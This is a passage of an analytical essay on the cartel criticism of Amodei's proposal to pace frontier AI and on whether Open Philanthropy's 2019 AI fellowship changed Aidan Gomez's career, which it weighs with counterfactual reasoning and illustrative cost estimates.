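This is Gomez's strongest claim, and several people with no stake in Cohere agree with him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent without government backing, because if they earn far less than the staff working beside them, they will end up applying to join them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they also propose another way to structure safety talks. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also compared the policy to a cartel in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

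Four consumers who took a similar view sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Stan points out that the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake (*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The complaint relies on public statements, including Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption.

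The word "cartel" fits some parts of the plan better than others. A textbook cartel restricts supply to raise prices, and companies outside it often gain. If only the leading labs slowed down, Cohere would have more time to catch up. Cohere would lose if the rules applied to everyone and only big companies could afford to comply, or if the slowdown kept companies in their current ranking. Amodei gave some grounds for suspecting the latter when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

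Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that joint testing and sharing information could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust action might deter companies even when the benefits were clear. One solution, proposed in Lawfare, is for regulators to say that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against the harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. That would give companies some legal certainty without exempting them from the law. A joint pause is harder to accommodate this way, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent one. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, thinks the companies are too competitive for a cartel to hold together anyway.

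Gomez's comparison with the rating agencies also has limits. They failed because they were too lenient with the companies that paid them. That is a good reason to ask who pays AI evaluators and how new ones can qualify, but not a reason to do without them.

The best reply to Gomez is that Amodei wants governments to make the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July, two months before the cartel charge, that he favoured a federal agency with the power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, which is closer to what Gomez fears. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both AI's role in building its successors and the overall pace of progress.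 A company that drafts a law can still tilt it in its own favour, but Congress, the courts and voters would have the final say. Gomez's objection therefore applies much more to the voluntary agreements companies might make before such a law exists.

Gomez and Amodei both have money at stake. Cohere markets itself as independent of the American AI giants, and Gomez gave the Toronto speech to investors six weeks before Canada announced its investment. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow the race down. That is a reason to check their claims more carefully, but it doesn't make either argument wrong.

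The disagreement about interim agreements depends partly on how soon serious danger might arrive. If a takeover is as remote as Gomez said in 2023, waiting for legislation carries little risk, and competitors have no good reason to be allowed to agree on their speed in the meantime. If Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is roughly right, a law could easily come too late, and a narrow, supervised and temporary waiver looks less risky than waiting.

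## What difference the fellowship made

Whether the fellowship was money well spent depends on its counterfactual value, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so Gomez's later career alone can't settle the question. The award could have helped him finish his doctorate, changed his research, affected the founding of Cohere, or brought him into a community whose members influenced each other. Neither he nor Open Philanthropy seems to have said publicly which of these happened, so the answers are mostly inferences from dates, rules and later careers.

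### Would Gomez have finished his doctorate anyway?

Gomez would almost certainly have pursued his doctorate without the fellowship. When Open Philanthropy chose him, he had already started at Oxford, had a research post at Google Brain and had co-written one of the best-known papers in his field. Strong doctoral students in machine learning rarely go without funding, and he also held a Clarendon Scholarship, which normally covers fees and living costs. When he did interrupt his studies, he did so to start a company.

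The award was therefore probably fungible, meaning it could replace money Gomez would have had anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Oxford had set aside $150,000 for the rest of his doctorate and Open Philanthropy then offered $290,000. If Oxford took its money back, Gomez would be $140,000 better off and Oxford could spend its $150,000 on another student, perhaps in a subject unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy would in effect have funded that student. If Oxford let Gomez keep both, he would have more money but be no more likely to finish a degree that was already paid for.

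In its October 2021 call for applications, Open Philanthropy welcomed students who already had funding if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them. Lydia Liu, one of Gomez's classmates, already had a Microsoft fellowship when she was chosen. Ria Kalluri, another classmate, has also had support from Stanford's engineering school and the MacArthur Foundation, according to the Paul and Daisy Soros Fellowship's *About Pratyusha Kalluri*. Keeping people in graduate school was probably not Open Philanthropy's main aim, since it would then have looked for students who couldn't otherwise afford it.

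Extra money can still help a student who has enough, for example by paying for a shorter commute or help with time-consuming chores. How much it helped Gomez depends on the dates of his Clarendon funding and how much of the fellowship he drew, neither of which is public.

### Did the award change his research?

There is little sign that the fellowship made a difference. On a page of suggested topics, Open Philanthropy said its basic aim was to enable excellent researchers to "think through for themselves" which work was most valuable. Its examples centred on alignment, and many concerned reward learning (teaching a system goals that are too complex to write down), reliability (making it behave well on unfamiliar inputs or inputs designed to fool it) or interpretability (making its internal workings understandable). This version of the page mentions Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so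 it is too late to have influenced Gomez's application, but it is a reasonable guide to what the funder hoped fellows would come to care about.

The Gomez paper closest to the fellowship's aims is the 2020 one on detecting Dutch sentences in the input of a German translation system, which is about reliability. It appeared a year after the award, so the fellowship could have influenced it. But Yarin Gal, his supervisor and co-author, was already well known for research on measuring models' uncertainty, which explains the topic at least as well. Gomez's main research remained on efficiency, moving from more efficient neural networks before the award to more efficient ways to train them after it.

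Even students with independent funding usually need to work on something their supervisor is excited about to get much help. This limits how far any fellowship can redirect someone who has already chosen a research group. Gomez's application might show whether he had planned to work on safety and drifted away from it, or had told Open Philanthropy all along that he would work on scale.

### Did it help to start Cohere?

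The fellowship probably did little to help Gomez start Cohere, even though the company started within months of the award. A fellowship could give a founder an income before the company has one, but Gomez could have earned far more at Google than a stipend of about $40,000. It could also impress investors, though they would surely have cared more about the transformer paper. Gomez also already knew Ivan Zhang, one of his two co-founders, through FOR.ai.

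The award might have delayed Cohere slightly, because it paid Gomez to remain a student. The fellowship's later rules were flexible enough that any delay would be small. Knowing more would require the date when the founders decided to start the company and a record of what Gomez and Open Philanthropy agreed about his funding at that point.

Even if Cohere somehow would not have existed without the award, AI would not necessarily have advanced much more slowly. Many of Cohere's customers could have bought language models elsewhere, and Gomez says the company is not trying to compete at the frontier. Its absence would probably have affected competition and Canadian industrial policy more than how soon anyone builds a dangerous system.

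### Did the fellows influence each other?

The community of fellows is the most plausible way for the fellowship to have mattered, since other scholarships didn't offer one. The 2019 class had less than a year before the pandemic stopped most travel, so it may have held only one or two of the planned gatherings before then. There is no public account of who attended or what they discussed.

Gomez didn't need the fellowship to meet people who thought about safety. Roger Grosse, his supervisor in Toronto, had some interest in the subject. Sören Mindermann, the lead author of the paper on choosing training data, had already co-written alignment research on how a machine might infer the preferences of irrational people.

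Gomez's November 2023 letter to Cohere's staff shows that the fellowship hadn't made him an ally of effective altruism, though without it he might have been either more hostile or less. That same month he accepted that researchers should study existential risks. The fellowship may have influenced that view, though plenty of people in AI who never had an Open Philanthropy grant would agree with it.

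### What became of the other fellows

The seven other members of the 2019 class have mostly stayed close to the interests they described at the time. Smitha Milli, who wanted AI to fit human values better, became a research scientist at Meta. The Foresight Institute's *Smitha Milli* lists Milli's subjects as the collective governance of AI and pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI serve people whose values differ. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Smitha Milli*, Open Philanthropy also funded Milli's earlier postdoc at Cornell Tech, which studied ways to reduce division on social media.

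Like Gomez, Julius Adebayo founded an AI company. He is chief executive of Guide Labs, which builds language models that people can understand from the start, instead of trying to explain them after training. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argued that AI systems are becoming more opaque as they become more capable on the way to superintelligence. According to MIT News, the company has released a model whose every output token (a word or piece of a word) can be traced to its origins in the training data. Guide Labs' work is much closer to what Open Philanthropy wanted than Cohere's is, though Adebayo was already working on interpretability before the award.

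Andrew Ilyas went to Stanford in 2024 to work on predictable and reliable machine learning (Stanford University, *A new Stein Fellow for 2024*). Lydia Liu became an assistant professor that year and studies the effects of algorithms on society and welfare (Princeton, *Lydia Liu*). Kalluri, who in 2019 hoped for a "more radical and equitable AI future", later examined with Agnew and colleagues how computer-vision research feeds into surveillance (*Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, 2025).

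The other two work on robots. Simchowitz, who joined Carnegie Mellon in January 2025, studies the theory of how robots learn. Siddharth Karamcheti, an assistant professor, wants robots to collaborate with people, according to Georgia Tech's *Siddharth Karamcheti*.

Whether this is a good result depends on what counts as safety research. Five of the seven do safety research if it includes any work on reliability or social harm, but only Milli and Adebayo come close if it means reducing the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, and neither is a clear case.

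All eight fellows went on to do work much like what their short 2019 profiles described. Gomez, for example, wanted to build bigger networks and then co-founded a company that builds large ones. This suggests that Open Philanthropy mostly selected people who already had a direction and did little to change it. The fellowship may have helped some of them keep going, but that is hard to tell from outside.

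Later classes focused more on safety. At least eight of the eleven fellows whom Open Philanthropy profiled in 2022 described work on making AI safe or getting it to do what people want, compared with two of eight in 2019. Adam Gleave, one of the eleven, co-founded the safety research nonprofit FAR AI in the year of his award. Collin Burns, a 2021 fellow, moved to OpenAI and worked on how weaker models might supervise stronger ones. But the 2021 class also included Jared Quincy Davis, who according to Open Philanthropy was motivated by AI's potential to speed up technological progress, so Gomez was not the only fellow with that outlook.

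The fellowship doesn't deserve credit for all of Gleave's or Burns's later work. Gleave was in the fifth year of a doctorate on closely related problems when he got the award. Timing alone is not a sound reason to blame the fellowship for Cohere or to credit it with FAR AI. Choosing committed people makes good outcomes more likely but leaves less for the fellowship to change. Gomez was a riskier choice, but the fellowship would have made a larger difference if it had led him to become similarly committed.

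### How one could find out

There appears to be no published evaluation of the programme. The nearest thing is *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which analysed more than 600 people from nine other AI safety and governance fellowships and found that over 10% went on to another fellowship. A similar count for Open Philanthropy's fellows would be useful, but it couldn't show what they would have done without the fellowship.

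A better test would compare fellows with the applicants whom Open Philanthropy narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar in talent and interests, so a difference in their later careers would probably come from the award. Open Philanthropy could do this with its own records, but five classes of fellows may be too few. Suppose 40% of the 40 fellows and 30% of 40 rejected applicants went into safety research. In groups that small, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 11 percentage points, which is more than the 10-point gap itself. Open Philanthropy would probably learn more by interviewing fellows, although people are not very good at judging what they would have done without an award.

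### What was the fellowship for?

Open Philanthropy's reasons for the award came up in a public online discussion in November 2019, six months after Gomez's class was announced. An anonymous writer asked why funders did not pay for more doctoral scholarships in AI safety, and had in mind up to three new ones a year. The writer argued that funders already supported several small groups of early-career researchers, such as Open Philanthropy's fellows. Safety-minded doctoral students outside these groups were not much weaker on average, the writer said, so they should be worth funding too.

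A member of Open Philanthropy's technical AI staff replied that most of its fellows were not early-career safety researchers. She also objected that a large group may be much weaker than the select group within it. The writer answered that if Open Philanthropy did not expect its fellows to do safety research, it must have a different reason for funding them, and excluded them. Someone else guessed that the fellowship was mostly a way to buy prestige for safety.

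The staff member's first point is easy to believe, because Open Philanthropy funded committed students separately. In 2018 it gave two of them a total of about $159,000 over two years to help grow the field of technical safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*. That is about $80,000 each, compared with $290,000 for a fellow in Gomez's class.

If the fellowship was instead meant to support people who would become influential in AI, as Karnofsky's 2016 essay suggests, then it should be judged by whether Gomez took the risks more seriously because of it, rather than by his papers. Open Philanthropy was right that he would be influential, but whether it influenced him at all is much more doubtful.

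Some people think funders should worry less about counterfactuals. In a discussion of the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for alignment research, one participant saw no point in rewarding a 67-page paper that was already under way when the contest began. One of the prize's funders replied that paying only for work that would not otherwise happen would save money, but the money would stay with the funder instead of going to a researcher doing useful work. The funder wanted good alignment research to be reliably paid for. A rule about counterfactuals would also push applicants to exaggerate how much their work depended on the money, which would make the truth harder to find.

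Rewarding research that would have happened anyway can make sense for a prize, because the judges can read the finished work and decide whether it is useful. This reasoning supports Gomez's fellowship less well. Paying someone for safety research they would have done anyway at least rewards the right thing and may encourage others, but paying for capabilities research on the same terms has no such benefit. The award to Gomez was therefore justified only if it had some chance of changing his mind or his work.

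### What a class of fellows might buy

The cost of each additional safety career depends on that chance, as a rough calculation shows. Every number in it is illustrative except the class's total cost of $2,325,000. If the award had a 10% chance of leading each of eight fellows to a career in safety research that they would not otherwise have had, the expected number of additional careers was 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, at about $2.9 million each.

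The possible harm is harder to estimate. If we assume a 20% chance that the awards also led to one extra career in capabilities research, and that such a career would cancel out the good done by one safety career, the expected loss is 0.2 safety careers. The last column of the table subtracts this loss.

| Chance of turning each fellow towards safety | Expected safety careers | Cost per career | Cost per career after the loss |
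|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | $29.1 million | no net gain |
| 5% | 0.4 | $5.8 million | $11.6 million |
| 10% | 0.8 | $2.9 million | $3.9 million |
| 25% | 2 | $1.2 million | $1.3 million |
| 50% | 4 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |

At 25% or more, the fellowship looks good if a safety career is worth a few million dollars to the funder, and including a modest harm from capabilities work hardly changes the result. At 5%, including the same harm doubles the price. The continuity in the 2019 class's careers suggests that the lower rows are too optimistic for that class, but the calculation leaves out benefits such as greater prestige for safety work or a small change in how a future chief executive thinks.

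The estimate's weakest point is that it treats all careers as equal. A few people do far more good or harm than the rest. If one company did as much harm as 100 safety careers did good, even a 1% chance that the award caused it to exist would mean an expected loss of one career, more than the 0.8 gained at 10%. A single outstanding safety researcher could change the result just as much in the other direction.

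### The case against the award, and the case for it

Nobody seems to have publicly criticised the award to Gomez by name, and the closest criticism is of other grants. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) objected that Open Philanthropy had paid professors to create tests of AI agents while they were also developing such agents. One of the grants gave Princeton $1,045,620 for a test based on software engineering.

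One could make a similar case against the 2019 award. Gomez was likely to succeed anyway, and the fellowship gave him money he probably didn't need and some standing as a person concerned about AI's long-term effects. He then built a company in a competitive industry and used his position to call the extinction debate absurd. The same money could have gone to an applicant with a real interest in safety and no other funding. On this view, that lost opportunity matters more than Cohere, because the funder's choice certainly affected who received a fellowship but probably had little effect on whether Cohere existed.

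One defence of the award is that Open Philanthropy was betting on the influence of a whole class, since it couldn't know in 2019 which students would lead laboratories or companies. The bet cost little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it was giving away each year by 2022. Picking only students who already agreed with it would have done little to close the gap Karnofsky had described between safety and mainstream machine learning. A funder that makes such bets should expect some fellows to make choices it disagrees with.

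That is also why one outcome is weak evidence about the selection policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each fellow has a 10% chance of going on to lead a company that speeds up AI under a sound policy, and a 20% chance under a careless one. A class of eight would then include at least one such founder 57% of the time under the sound policy and 83% under the careless one. Someone who thought the two policies equally likely, and then learned only that the class included at least one such founder, should now think there is a 59% chance that the policy was careless. If there was exactly one, the sound policy would be slightly more likely, because a careless policy would more often produce two or more.

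People also discuss Gomez because he became famous. Among 40 fellows, the chance of at least one such founder is more than 98% under either policy, so finding one is almost no evidence for one policy over the other. It is fairer to criticise Open Philanthropy based on what it knew in May 2019, which was that Gomez wanted to build networks with trillions of parameters.
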